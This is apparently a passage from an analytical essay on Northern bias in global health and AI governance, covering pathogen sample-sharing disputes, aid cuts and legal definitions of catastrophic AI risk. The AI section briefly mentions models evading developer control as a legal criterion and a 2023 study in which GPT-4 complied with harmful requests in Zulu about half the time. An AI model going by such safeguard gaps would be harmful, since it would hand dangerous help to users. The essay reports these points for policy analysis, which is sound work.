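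The security spending that displaced care for endemic disease was military. One year of cuts, at 12 per cent of the 2024 total, comes to about $6 billion. The Pandemic Fund had awarded less than a sixth of that by the end of 2024, so even if all its money had been taken from malaria and HIV programmes, the loss would have been small by comparison. The cuts are still consistent with a broader Northern bias, since wealthy governments put their own budgets and borders first, but they count against the narrower claim that outbreak work takes the money. They also bear out Elbe's warning, because the State Department's HIV programmes were cut even though it ran them through a Bureau of Global Health Security and Diplomacy.

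Poorer governments have replaced some of the lost aid. Think Global Health reports that 49 of 54 African countries have raised their health spending. In low-income countries, government health spending per person grew by an average of 8 per cent a year between 2024 and 2026, but total spending per person, including aid, still fell by 3 per cent a year. Past research gave little reason to expect even this partial replacement. Apeagyei and colleagues cite work which found that governments cut their own health spending by 62 cents for each extra dollar of health aid given through them, but made no significant increase when they lost a dollar. Critics of health security rarely mention this kind of diversion, which can follow from aid for any disease.

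The Global Fund also has less to distribute. Devex's *Global Fund fundraising shortfall hits country allocations* reports country grants of $10.78 billion for 2026 to 2028, down from the $13.1 billion originally allocated for the previous three years, which the fund later cut by $1.43 billion.

### Deaths from the cuts

Estimates of the deaths vary widely, mainly because they answer different questions.

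*Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts* (Kenny and Sandefur, 2025) is the best guide to what has already happened. Using American financial data through September 2025, Kenny and Sandefur estimated between 500,000 and 1 million lives lost based on the decline in money paid out, and between 670,000 and 1.6 million based on the decline in obligations, which are money the government has legally committed to spend. The second range is higher because new commitments fell further than payments did, so some of those deaths would come later and the government could still prevent them.

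Other projections assume harsher or broader cuts. *Insulated at home, indispensable abroad*, an article on India's health strategy, cites a model in which all American funding ends and nobody replaces it. The model projects about 4.1 million additional AIDS deaths between 2025 and 2030 (range 1.6 million to 6.6 million) and about 607,000 additional tuberculosis deaths. The United States has not ended all its funding, so these figures are too high as forecasts of present policy. *Financing the transition* cites a projection of 9.4 million additional deaths by 2030 in 93 countries from cuts to all kinds of aid, not only health.

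The effect also depends on how much of a country's care donors were paying for. According to *Effects of reductions in US foreign assistance on HIV, tuberculosis, family planning*, a modelling study, the United States provided 73 per cent of donor funding for HIV and 50 per cent for tuberculosis. It provided only 27 and 8 per cent of all spending on these diseases in low- and middle-income countries, which includes what their own governments and patients pay. South Africa pays for most of its own HIV treatment, so it can absorb a cut that would close clinics in Malawi.

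Measured deaths do not yet show a reversal on the scale of the larger projections. WHO estimated 1.1 million tuberculosis deaths for 2025, slightly fewer than the 1.23 million it had estimated for 2024. This offers only a little reassurance, because WHO revises these estimates and bases them partly on case reports, which cuts to health services make less complete. People who lose HIV treatment may also live for several years before they die. The Global Fund's *Progress Against the World’s Deadliest Infectious Diseases Is on a Knife-Edge* (2026) reports that people working on the three diseases feared dramatic reversals when the cuts began, and describes the gains as still precarious.

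The US government probably has better evidence for HIV. PEPFAR has long collected detailed results from the clinics it supports, including how many people are on treatment. But the United States has again failed to release its HIV data, according to Think Global Health's *World AIDS Day*, published in December 2026, and without them nobody outside the government can tell whether American spending is still saving lives as intended.

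## Who supplies the samples and who gets the vaccines

When a state reports an outbreak, foreign laboratories usually want samples of the pathogen so they can track how it is changing and develop countermeasures. Critics complain that poorer countries give the samples away and then wait behind richer ones for the resulting products. These critics want benefit-sharing, in which whoever supplies samples or data gets a share of what others make from them.

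### From a hospital in Indonesia to a vaccine factory

Between July 2005 and December 2007 Indonesia reported 116 human cases of H5N1 avian influenza, the most in the world, and 81 per cent of the patients died, according to Hong, in *Viral Sovereignty*. A sample from one of them would have travelled roughly like this:

1. Doctors at one of 100 designated hospitals took a specimen and sent it to a reference laboratory in Jakarta for testing.
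2. Indonesian specialists sent a specimen to a foreign laboratory in WHO's influenza network, which confirmed the diagnosis and read the virus's genetic sequence.
3. A laboratory in the network made a weakened strain that factories could grow safely, and gave it to vaccine companies.
4. A company developed a vaccine and often patented some part of it.
5. The company sold the doses, in many cases to governments that had signed purchase agreements long before any pandemic.

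Indonesia lost practical control of a specimen once it left the country. Under WHO's guidelines, laboratories were not to pass a virus outside the network without the consent of the country it came from, but Indonesia had no contract it could enforce. Once a company had a vaccine to sell, Indonesia had no more claim to it than any other customer.

A company may no longer need a physical sample to develop a vaccine. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna, working from the sequence alone, injected its first trial volunteer on 16 March. A country therefore gives up control sooner by publishing a sequence than by mailing a sample.

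How much control a country gives up when it shares a sequence depends partly on the database. GenBank lets anyone download a sequence without registering, while GISAID requires users to identify themselves. Pathoplexus, a newer database, lets scientists choose between releasing a sequence openly and temporarily restricting its use. In 2026, researchers in Switzerland put a hantavirus sequence there with no restrictions, while Ugandan and Congolese researchers restricted the use of their Ebola sequences, according to Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty*. These restrictions mainly protect the scientists' chance to publish first and don't give the Congolese government any claim on a vaccine.

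### Indonesia stops sharing

Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, first faced the shortage of countermeasures in 2005, when Indonesians were falling ill with H5N1. She had found money for the antiviral drug Tamiflu but could not buy any, because wealthy countries without a single human case were stockpiling it. Australia and Thailand eventually shared some of their supplies. *Haggling over viruses* (Elbe, 2010), the fullest study of the dispute, takes this account from her memoir.

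In 2006 an Australian journalist told her that a company in Australia was developing a vaccine from the strain that Indonesia had sent to WHO's network. Companies later offered such vaccines to Indonesia at commercial prices, which the government said it could not afford for more than 220 million people. Intellectual Property Watch's *Indonesian Avian Flu Stance Reveals Potential Weakness In Global System* (2007) quotes an Indonesian official complaining of an "unfair mechanism". A WHO official told the same publication that the market for influenza vaccine had until then been a "north-north process".

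Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 samples in December 2006. It would resume only if recipients signed an agreement recognising the viruses as Indonesian and developing countries got better access to vaccines and other benefits.

In February 2007, WHO offered Supari a laboratory upgrade and as much vaccine as Indonesia needed. She refused because she did not want her country to depend on charity. Her refusal seems inconsistent with the accusation that she only wanted a better deal for Indonesia, though she may also have enjoyed the fight. In late March, Indonesia made an interim agreement to resume sharing, and health ministers from 18 Asia-Pacific countries called on WHO to set up a fairer system, according to Malaysiakini's *Furthering the common good*. But the dispute continued, and by the Geneva meeting of November 2007, where delegates also quarrelled over the phrase "global health security",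 Supari was demanding that WHO rebuild the whole system. The Non-Aligned Movement, then with well over 100 member states, backed her in May 2008.

### Viral sovereignty and the charge of endangering everyone

Supari claimed that a virus found in Indonesia belonged to Indonesia, and that the country therefore had a right to a share of the vaccine. People soon called this "viral sovereignty". The Jakarta Post (2008) describes a heated debate over whether a country has property rights over virus samples taken from patients on its territory.

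Indonesia's claim to the virus had some legal support. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity recognises that states have sovereign rights over their genetic resources, and it does not exclude viruses. But its drafters were thinking of plants and animals worth conserving, rather than harmful viruses such as H5N1. Viruses also cross borders, and Indonesia would have had little basis for claiming the same strain if it turned up in Vietnam.

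Many Western officials and researchers accused Indonesia of recklessly endangering the rest of the world. Indonesia had more human cases than any other country, so if H5N1 began to spread easily between people, it might well do so there first. Without Indonesian samples, scientists could not track the virus's evolution properly or be sure that vaccine stockpiles matched the most dangerous strain. Mike Leavitt, then US health secretary, accepted that access to vaccines was a legitimate concern but did not want it tied to samples. "World health should not be the subject of barter," he wrote. He also feared that once free sharing stopped, the demands would never end.

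The accusation of recklessness is partly fair, since withholding samples gave Indonesia leverage only because it put people at risk, Indonesians above all. But as Elbe points out, Leavitt's position also suited the United States best. It would have kept the samples coming and left the vaccines to whoever could pay.

Both sides damaged their own case. Supari said, without good evidence, that the United States might be using the samples to make biological weapons. Critics in the Western press speculated that her motives were selfish or political. Some Indonesian officials told a researcher in 2008 that Supari was distracting the public from other failures or courting nationalist voters.

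In Elbe's own explanation, the security framing played a large part. Western governments had spent two years describing H5N1 as a threat comparable to terrorism, which set off a rush for drugs and vaccines that poorer countries could see they would lose. The framing also made Indonesia's samples valuable, because frightened governments needed viruses they did not have at home, and the Indonesian strain was more virulent than the others. Supari recalled being happy to learn this because it meant "bargaining power!"

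The same framing can therefore both hurt and strengthen poorer states. No health minister could have made WHO negotiate by withholding samples of an ordinary malaria parasite. But the leverage lasts only while people fear the virus and no one else has samples of it.

Elbe warns against generalising from Indonesia's refusal, in which domestic politics played a large part. He notes that no other country had formally refused to share samples, even among those that supported Indonesia, and that none did so during the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. The pandemic is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the first H1N1 cases were in California and no developing country had anything to withhold.

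### The 2011 influenza bargain

The 2009 pandemic confirmed Supari's prediction about vaccines. Wealthy countries had already reserved most of the supply. WHO delivered 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, but deliveries began only in January 2010, when the worst was over in much of the world.

In May 2011 the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Under it, countries should promptly share influenza viruses that might cause a pandemic, and WHO makes the users give something back. It has three main parts:

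- A standard contract between laboratories in WHO's network. They may pass the viruses on only under agreed terms, and should not seek patents on the shared materials themselves.
- A separate contract between WHO and each company that receives the viruses. A maker of vaccines or antivirals must choose at least two commitments from a list. It can donate at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as the doses leave the factory, for example, reserve at least 10 per cent for WHO at affordable prices, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries.
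- A yearly payment. Companies that use the network together pay half of its running costs, set at $28 million a year. WHO spends most of this on laboratories and preparations in countries that need them, and keeps the rest for responding to a pandemic.

Indonesia got much of what it had asked for, most importantly a contract instead of reliance on goodwill. Companies have made the payments, and WHO has signed contracts with most of the large influenza vaccine makers. But the companies have not yet had to supply the promised doses, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009. The contracts also bind only the companies, not the governments of the countries where they make the vaccines. In 2021 India, usually a leading voice for the Global South on this subject, held back vaccine exports when its own people were dying of COVID-19. A government in Europe or North America would probably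 do the same.

The Framework has two other gaps. It covers only influenza with pandemic potential, and it defines the shared materials as physical ones. This leaves the status of genetic sequences unclear, so a company that can build its vaccine from a published sequence may never have to sign an agreement under the Framework.

### The 20 per cent in the Pandemic Agreement

COVID-19 fell into the first gap, and COVAX, the international scheme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, had to compete for doses that wealthy governments had already ordered. WHO's members then negotiated a wider treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which the Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025. Countries cannot begin joining until negotiators finish an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), and the treaty will enter into force only once at least 60 have joined (Greenup and Morich, 2025, *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted*).

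Under Article 12, countries are to share samples and sequences quickly, and users are to share the benefits "on an equal footing". In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer gives WHO access to a target of 20 per cent of its vaccines, drugs and tests as it makes them. It must donate at least 10 per cent of its production and reserve the rest of the 20 per cent for WHO at affordable prices.

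Some arithmetic shows what this might mean. A 2009 report for the Gates Foundation, which Elbe cites, estimated that the world could make 2.5 billion doses of H5N1 vaccine in the first year of a pandemic. Suppose that every manufacturer takes part and that each person needs two doses:

20% × 2.5 billion = 500 million doses, enough for 250 million people

That is about the population of Indonesia when Supari was minister. Twenty per cent is far below developing countries' share of the world's population, and they would still have to compete for the other 2 billion doses. The improvement is mostly in timing, because WHO would have doses for health workers and the oldest patients from the first weeks of production, when it had none in 2009.

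Only "participating" companies have these obligations, so a company that never joins the system owes nothing. It is unsettled what companies would owe in a PHEIC, the lower level of alarm. During the Ebola PHEIC of 2026, the DRC and Uganda shared their sequences without any guaranteed share of future products, though an Ebola vaccine would go mainly to central Africa anyway, since few people elsewhere need one. According to Health Policy Watch, the European Union has begun to accept that some organised benefit-sharing should apply in a PHEIC too.

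### Two models for the annex

Negotiators missed their first deadline in May 2026, and the Assembly gave them up to another year. Since July they have been considering two rival designs. *Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes the African states' "federated" model and the European Union's "hybrid" model, the second of which other developed countries support.

| | Federated model | Hybrid model |
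|---|---|---|
| Where the material stays | Samples and data stay with the country or a regional centre | Samples pass through a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, and sequences can go to open or registered databases |
| What a company must accept first | The provider's terms and a benefit-sharing contract with WHO | Obligations that vary with the type of user and the level of emergency |
| Main attraction | Nobody gets access before agreeing to give something back | Scientists can go on using the databases they already know |
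| Main objection | It could slow research and drive users elsewhere | Users could take sequences anonymously and owe nothing |

The two proposals are closer than the speeches suggest. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, notes that both include a laboratory network under WHO, binding contracts and a permanent identifier linking each sequence to its sample. *PABS hybrid landing zone* (2026), the slides for the hybrid proposal, states that no country would have to share openly. The real dispute is about when a user's obligations begin and whether anyone can avoid them.

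The African states hold that access and benefit-sharing are inseparable. Their model copies a European network for human genomic data, in which a researcher queries the data and receives only the results. They say the network can respond in 5 to 30 minutes. The model may work well for tracking how a virus spreads, but a vaccine designer needs the sequence itself, and it is less clear how a system from which "only the results leave" would provide it. Algeria, speaking for the group in July, also wanted to cover products developed from the sequences, so that companies could not avoid their obligations through later inventions. *Pandemic Talks Consider Two Opposing Models for Pathogen Sharing* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that African governments were still working out the details.

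The Group for Equity wants standard contracts with manufacturers. Its 33 members include Indonesia, India, Brazil, South Africa and China. China makes vaccines on a very large scale, so the split is not simply between countries that have viruses and countries that have factories. In December 2025, more than 80 states, mainly from this group and Africa, submitted draft contracts. *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that these states also want companies to pay a subscription, transfer technology and license their products to other manufacturers.

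The European Union objects to what its chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, calls a "transactional approach". It and other industrialised countries say that full obligations from the earliest stage of research would burden small companies and push scientists to work outside the system. Indonesia replied for the Group for Equity that there is nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has promised (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

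Countries also disagree about how much users should pay. Some think payments should only cover the cost of running the system, and others want payments to rise with a product's commercial value.

The developing countries have the better legal argument. South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System Implementing the Equal Footing Requirement* (2026) holds that Article 12 does not allow an annex that obliges states to share while companies choose whether to join. That is a natural reading of "equal footing", and in May 2026 the Assembly expressly asked negotiators to develop legally binding contracts. The wording is less decisive about databases, because a contract does not bind a company that never signed it and downloads the sequence from somewhere else.

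The talks were still unfinished in early December 2026. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September delegates were discussing which pathogens the annex should cover and whether to exclude influenza, which already has its own rules. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that when the ninth round opened on 2 November, Indonesia said no country wanted its response to the next pandemic to depend on charity. Supari had used nearly the same words almost twenty years earlier. The article also reports that Anne-Claire Amprou of France, who helped lead the original treaty talks to consensus, was joining as co-chair. The round ended without an annex, and governments now aim to finish it for the Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic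 Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

### Samples in return for American aid

The United States is building its own system outside WHO. In September 2025 the State Department published the America First Global Health Strategy, which replaces much of the old aid with multiyear agreements with individual governments. Washington promises a declining amount of aid, and each government promises to pay for more of its own health care. The governments would also have to share pathogen samples and data with the United States. Washington had signed nearly three dozen agreements by late April 2026, according to Health Policy Watch.

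Under a draft of the standard terms that leaked in November 2025, governments would share samples and genetic data for 25 years but receive aid for only five. The draft guaranteed them no share of the resulting vaccines or drugs. The final terms differ between countries, and the parties have not published all of them.

Several African institutions objected:

- In Kenya, which signed first and was to receive $1.6 billion over five years, the High Court suspended the transfer of health data in December 2025, a week after the signing. A consumer group had argued that it would breach Kenyans' privacy. The government replied that it would share only totals, without names.
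- Zimbabwe withdrew from talks on about $367 million of aid in February 2026. Its government complained that it would have to hand over biological samples with no guarantee of access to anything that came from them. The American embassy said it would wind down its health aid to the country.
- Zambia asked for changes to its draft the same month, saying that part of it did not serve the country's interests.

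The American case starts with waste in US health aid. The strategy says only about 40 per cent of that aid paid for medical supplies and frontline health workers, while the rest went on management, technical advice and overheads. Direct agreements should move more of the money to clinics and give governments control of programmes that foreign charities used to run. Washington can also argue for access to samples on the grounds that American taxpayers are entitled to early warning in return for billions of dollars, and that a country outside WHO needs its own source of viruses. American laboratories and companies are among the most likely to produce a vaccine, so letting them start earlier should make one available sooner.

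Some of this is persuasive, and a government could sensibly sign such an agreement. Kenya's is worth about $320 million a year, more than eleven times what all the companies in the influenza framework together pay for the whole world. The PABS system has not paid out any money so far.

But much of the aid pays for HIV treatment that the United States was already providing, and that funding will shrink under the first 15 agreements. These governments are each making a new concession, one at a time, to keep some of what they had, after the cuts of 2025 showed what they might lose by refusing. The leaked terms fit the charge of Northern bias better than any other arrangement for sharing samples, because they give the wealthy state a long and definite right to the samples and the poorer one no right to the products.

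The agreements also weaken the WHO talks. Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute compares the agreements to termites in the wood of a house still under construction. An American company that can get a virus through its own government has less reason to sign a contract with WHO, and several of the companies whose signatures matter most are American.

### Whether conditions slow the response

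The strongest practical objection to benefit-sharing is that poor countries would suffer from any delay too. COVID-19 gives an idea of the size of the risk. Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths worldwide in their first year. About 7.4 million of those were in the 92 poorer countries that qualified for subsidised doses. If a dispute over samples had held up every vaccine by one month, a very crude estimate of the cost in those countries is:

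7.4 million ÷ 12 = about 600,000 deaths

The study also estimated that, if every country had met WHO's target of vaccinating 40 per cent of its people by the end of 2021, again about 600,000 more deaths would have been prevented. My division wrongly treats every month alike, when few people had been vaccinated in the first months. Still, a rule that got doses to poorer countries on time but delayed the vaccine by a month could lead to roughly as many deaths there as it prevented.

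There is less evidence of actual delay. During the Zika emergency of early 2016, foreign health officials complained that Brazil was sharing too few samples, and American researchers had to work partly with older viruses from elsewhere. Brazil had not yet issued the rules for applying its new law on genetic resources, so its scientists were unsure what they could legally send abroad. The law did hinder sharing, but more because its terms were unclear than because Brazil was demanding benefits.

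Northern laboratories impose conditions on sharing viruses as well. In 2012 a doctor in Saudi Arabia sent a sample of the then unknown MERS virus to Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. Erasmus identified the virus, applied for a patent and required other laboratories to sign an agreement before receiving it. A Saudi deputy health minister said this delayed the development of tests. Erasmus denied this and said it had sent the virus to every suitable laboratory that asked.

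An existing agreement does not guarantee fast sharing either. American officials complained in 2018 that China had withheld samples of H7N9, another dangerous avian influenza, for more than a year, although the influenza framework had been in place since 2011. By contrast, the Ugandan and Congolese scientists who restricted the use of their Ebola sequences in 2026 still let everyone see them. None of these cases shows how much conditions on sharing delayed a vaccine.

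A company that has to negotiate with a ministry after people start dying could spend weeks agreeing terms, while one that signed a standard contract years earlier could ask for the virus the same day. This supports the developing countries' demand for standard contracts, but it is a weaker argument for the federated model, where each country or region could add its own terms.

In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing from the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, Love (2026) proposes leaving samples and sequences out of the bargain. Love argues that withholding them gives countries little leverage, because companies can often get the same pathogen elsewhere, and that it hinders the scientific cooperation that vaccines depend on. Governments would instead require any company that wants to sell a pandemic product to show that it has a binding access agreement with WHO. The main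 reply on leverage came from Pakistan, which spoke for WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region in November. It argued that the existence of a sequence somewhere does not guarantee timely, lawful and traceable access, and that countries will share faster when they can see what they get in return.

A large advantage of Love's proposal is that it would reach an American company that got its virus through a bilateral agreement, if the company wanted to sell in Europe or India. It would also let scientists share sequences freely. Its weakness is that governments would have to enforce it during an emergency, when a health minister with full hospitals would find it very hard to turn away a working vaccine from a manufacturer that had not signed with WHO. The rule would therefore need to get companies to sign before the emergency began.

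## Which AI harms count as catastrophic, and for whom

Governments began to take frontier AI seriously as a possible source of disaster in 2023, and some critics had already found a Northern bias in that way of thinking. A catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes mass death or comparable damage through misuse, accident or loss of human control. The critics object that this category excludes harms AI is already causing in the Global South, much as the criteria for health emergencies exclude malaria deaths at their usual rate.

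AI companies set criteria for catastrophic harm before any legislature did. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI set the threshold at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (OpenAI also counted grave injuries). Companies then test models for abilities that might lead to harm on that scale. They commonly test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Many also test whether it could automate AI research, which might let AI improve faster than people can control it.

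### Definitions in American and European law

California enacted the first American state law on these risks, SB 53, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI legislation, gives the definition. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes in a single incident:

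- death or serious injury for more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property

The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
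- evading the control of its developer or user

Legislators excluded lawful federal government activity, harm that the model did not materially contribute to, and information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form.

These conditions exclude some harms that are large enough to meet the definition's low numerical thresholds. If a criminal gang used a model to help black out a city but directed every step itself, the blackout would probably not count, because the clause on cyberattacks covers only those a model carries out without oversight. If American forces lawfully used a model to choose targets abroad, the resulting deaths would not count either.

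The definition, however, applies equally to victims in any country. A chemical attack that killed 60 people in Nairobi with expert-level help from a model would qualify. Any bias is in who is told about it. Developers report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the law says those reports may go to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it does not mention the government of the country where the people died. If lives are in imminent danger, the developer must, within 24 hours, warn an appropriate authority, which might in some cases be a foreign one.

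New York's RAISE Act now has the same definition as California's law. The original version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion. An early draft of California's bill had also used 100 deaths, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that Hochul had threatened to veto New York's bill or replace its whole text with California's, and that the sponsor agreed to a compromise. She signed the resulting amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The figure of 50 therefore seems to come more from bargaining than from any calculation about risk.

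The amended text, New York Legislature's *A. 9449*, differs from California's law in other ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A fall in a company's share value does not count as lost property. New York officials may also pass reports to "other governmental entities" at their discretion, a vague phrase that might include foreign ones.

The European Union's AI Act has no number of deaths or dollars. It uses the term "systemic risk", and the legal definition appears in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of a voluntary code for companies that make general-purpose AI (GPAI). A systemic risk has these features:

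- It is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones.
- It has "a significant impact on the Union market". The impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the developer to the businesses that build on the model.

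According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign the code must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They must also look for other systemic risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives harm to democratic processes as an example. Companies must report even a single death within 10 days, and serious harm to someone's health or a breach of EU law on fundamental rights within 15 days.

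The European definition covers many more kinds of harm than the American ones, but its geographic scope is narrower. Taken literally, it would exclude a disaster confined to Senegal unless the disaster also affected the Union market. This may matter little for biological weapons, since a model that could help someone build one in Dakar could do the same in Paris. It matters more for local risks, such as a model that gives dangerous medical advice only in Wolof.

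### The harms that critics want to add

Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, worry that governments concentrate on the technical side of safety and overlook AI's social and economic effects, to which Africa is more vulnerable. They and other critics point to several kinds of harm:

- Failures in local languages. Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues found in 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-4 complied with harmful requests in English less than 1 per cent of the time, but with the same requests in Zulu about half the time. Developers have released many models since then, so the figures are out of date. Segun and colleagues want safety tests in at least 25 African languages.
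- Data labour. People in poorer countries do much of the work of labelling the data that models learn from. In January 2023 Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI.
- Surveillance. Ugandan police said that facial recognition cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists fear that the government will use the cameras against its opponents. Activists in Zimbabwe have similar fears about cameras in Bulawayo.
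- Job loss. Many poorer countries have built export industries on cheap labour, including call centres and other office work that AI may soon do for less.
- Dependence on foreign firms. Chinese and American companies supply much of Africa's cloud computing, and Huawei plans to invest $430 million in data centres there. Segun and colleagues call this "something of a digital land grab".

Segun and colleagues also discuss election manipulation, with evidence of uneven quality. OpenAI did ban accounts that had used ChatGPT to write comments and articles about Ghana's presidential election. But for the claim that AI-altered audio inflamed ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 election, they cite a BBC article about false claims over candidates' academic qualifications.

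Most of these harms fall outside the American definitions, whatever their size. Job losses do not count as property damage. A government that uses a model to help jail its critics one at a time may never cause a single incident with more than 50 victims, and the model would not be evading anyone's control. The "single incident" requirement resembles the IHR's comparison with the usual number of deaths, because both capture sudden events better than steady tolls.

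The charge of omission is weaker against the European code, because manipulation is one of its four required risks and its wider list includes fundamental rights. The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, which governments commissioned after the first AI summit, also covers social and economic effects as "systemic risks", and Segun and colleagues adopt its categories. The charge therefore fits the American laws and the companies' frameworks better than the whole field.

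Supporters of a short list can justify leaving out some harms. A facial recognition camera in Kampala does not need a frontier model, so a law about frontier models would not stop its misuse. Wages for data labellers are a matter for labour law. A legislature that put everything into one statute would probably produce a definition too broad to enforce, and the concept of human security had the same problem.

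That answer works best where the other laws exist. A Californian who objects to surveillance can turn to privacy law and to courts that are fairly likely to apply it. Many Global South countries have no data protection law or don't enforce the one they have. Segun and colleagues report that only 26.8 per cent of the African states measured by one index showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. Leaving a harm out of American law may therefore do little harm in California but leave people elsewhere with no protection from the company that made the product.

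Safeguards that fail in some languages are the exception, because those failures also belong on the catastrophic list. If a model will explain how to make a weapon when asked in Zulu, a person in Ohio can get the same instructions by using translation software. SB 53 requires developers to publish which languages a model supports, but it does not require them to test its safeguards in each one.

### Vulnerability and the word "existential"

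Two doctoral researchers, Aditya Singh and Daniel Vale, made an early version of the charge in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, written around 2021 for the AI Now Institute, an American research group. They were responding to a debate about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

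Singh and Vale objected that this way of thinking covers only the hazard, such as an asteroid or a hostile AI. The harm also depends on how exposed people are to the hazard and how vulnerable they are once it reaches them. The same malicious software might cut power to a hospital in Munich and another in Lilongwe. If only the Munich hospital has working generators, patients in Lilongwe face a much greater risk. Singh and Vale concluded that ordinary AI could already threaten the survival of some Southern populations, through autonomous weapons, the collapse of outsourced work, and the mining and electronic waste that come with AI.

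The argument about vulnerability is right, and safety engineers reason in much the same way, but it does not mean that poorer places are always more at risk. A village clinic that keeps its records on paper is at little risk from an attack on hospital computers because its exposure is so low.

The argument that such harms are "existential" is weaker. Losing a call-centre job can ruin a family, but it does not threaten a population's survival unless a great deal else goes wrong, and Singh and Vale did not show that it would. Their military evidence has a similar gap. They argued that Northern states mostly operate autonomous weapons against Southern people, but one of their main sources on civilian deaths, from 2012, is about drones with human pilots.

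Their warning about jobs has not come true so far. They feared for workers in the Philippines, citing a forecast that bots could handle 35 per cent of call-centre work by the end of 2021. Employment in the Philippine outsourcing industry then rose from about 1.4 million in 2021 to about 1.8 million in 2024. AI models have become much more capable since, so those years are a poor guide to the next few.

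Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, made a more cautious argument in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. They accepted that existential risk from AI deserves to be taken seriously, but thought that its power to grab headlines diverted attention from harms happening now, such as biased algorithms, false information and lost privacy. They gave several reasons for distrusting the emphasis:

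- Technology companies were leading the ethical debate while profiting from AI. A 2019 review of 84 ethics guidelines had found none from Africa or South America.
- Many of the loudest warnings came from believers in longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan had asked why anyone holding such views would "invest in anti-malarial nets when there's a robot apocalypse to halt".
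- People rarely weighed AI against other existential risks, such as nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections, or against AI's possible benefits.

The complaint about representation is fair, but it concerns who wrote the guidelines, not whether the danger is real. The complaint about other risks is overstated, because the best-known public warning of 2023, which Jecker and colleagues quote, put AI in the same sentence as pandemics and nuclear war. They also assume, without offering evidence, that those other threats are at least as likely as AI to become existential.

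Jecker and colleagues were more persuasive about what people in different places value. They noted that some African philosophers think of past, present and future generations as one community. On that view, concern for future people grows out of obligations to people alive today rather than competing with them, and it is not a Western invention. They suggested that solidarity among the living might be the best preparation for any large disaster.

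Policy has since moved away from the debate that both works criticised. The American laws do not mention superintelligence, and a threshold of 50 people is far below human extinction. Companies and government institutes test models for dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, so the case for concern no longer rests only on thought experiments. The European code comes fairly close to the "wide-angle lens" that Jecker and colleagues wanted. Some African researchers have also used the idea of vulnerability to study catastrophic risk, which Singh and Vale had treated as a distraction.

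### An African definition of severe risk

In February 2026 Ireri and colleagues, most of them at African research organisations, proposed a taxonomy for finding the gravest AI risks to the continent. They observe that most safety tests take place in wealthy countries, where power is reliable and a doctor can check an AI's advice. Only 40 per cent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of the number that WHO considers necessary for universal coverage. An error that a doctor in a wealthy country would catch might therefore reach the patient. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced that they would bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

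A severe AI risk, in their taxonomy, has to meet three conditions:

- Scale. It could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause losses equal to 5 per cent of a country's GDP. Hundreds of deaths or grave injuries also count if they come within weeks.
- Amplification. The harm would not have reached that scale without frontier AI. This is a stricter test than California's, under which a model need only contribute materially.
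- Suddenness. The harm breaks with what came before, so quickly that ordinary institutions cannot cope.

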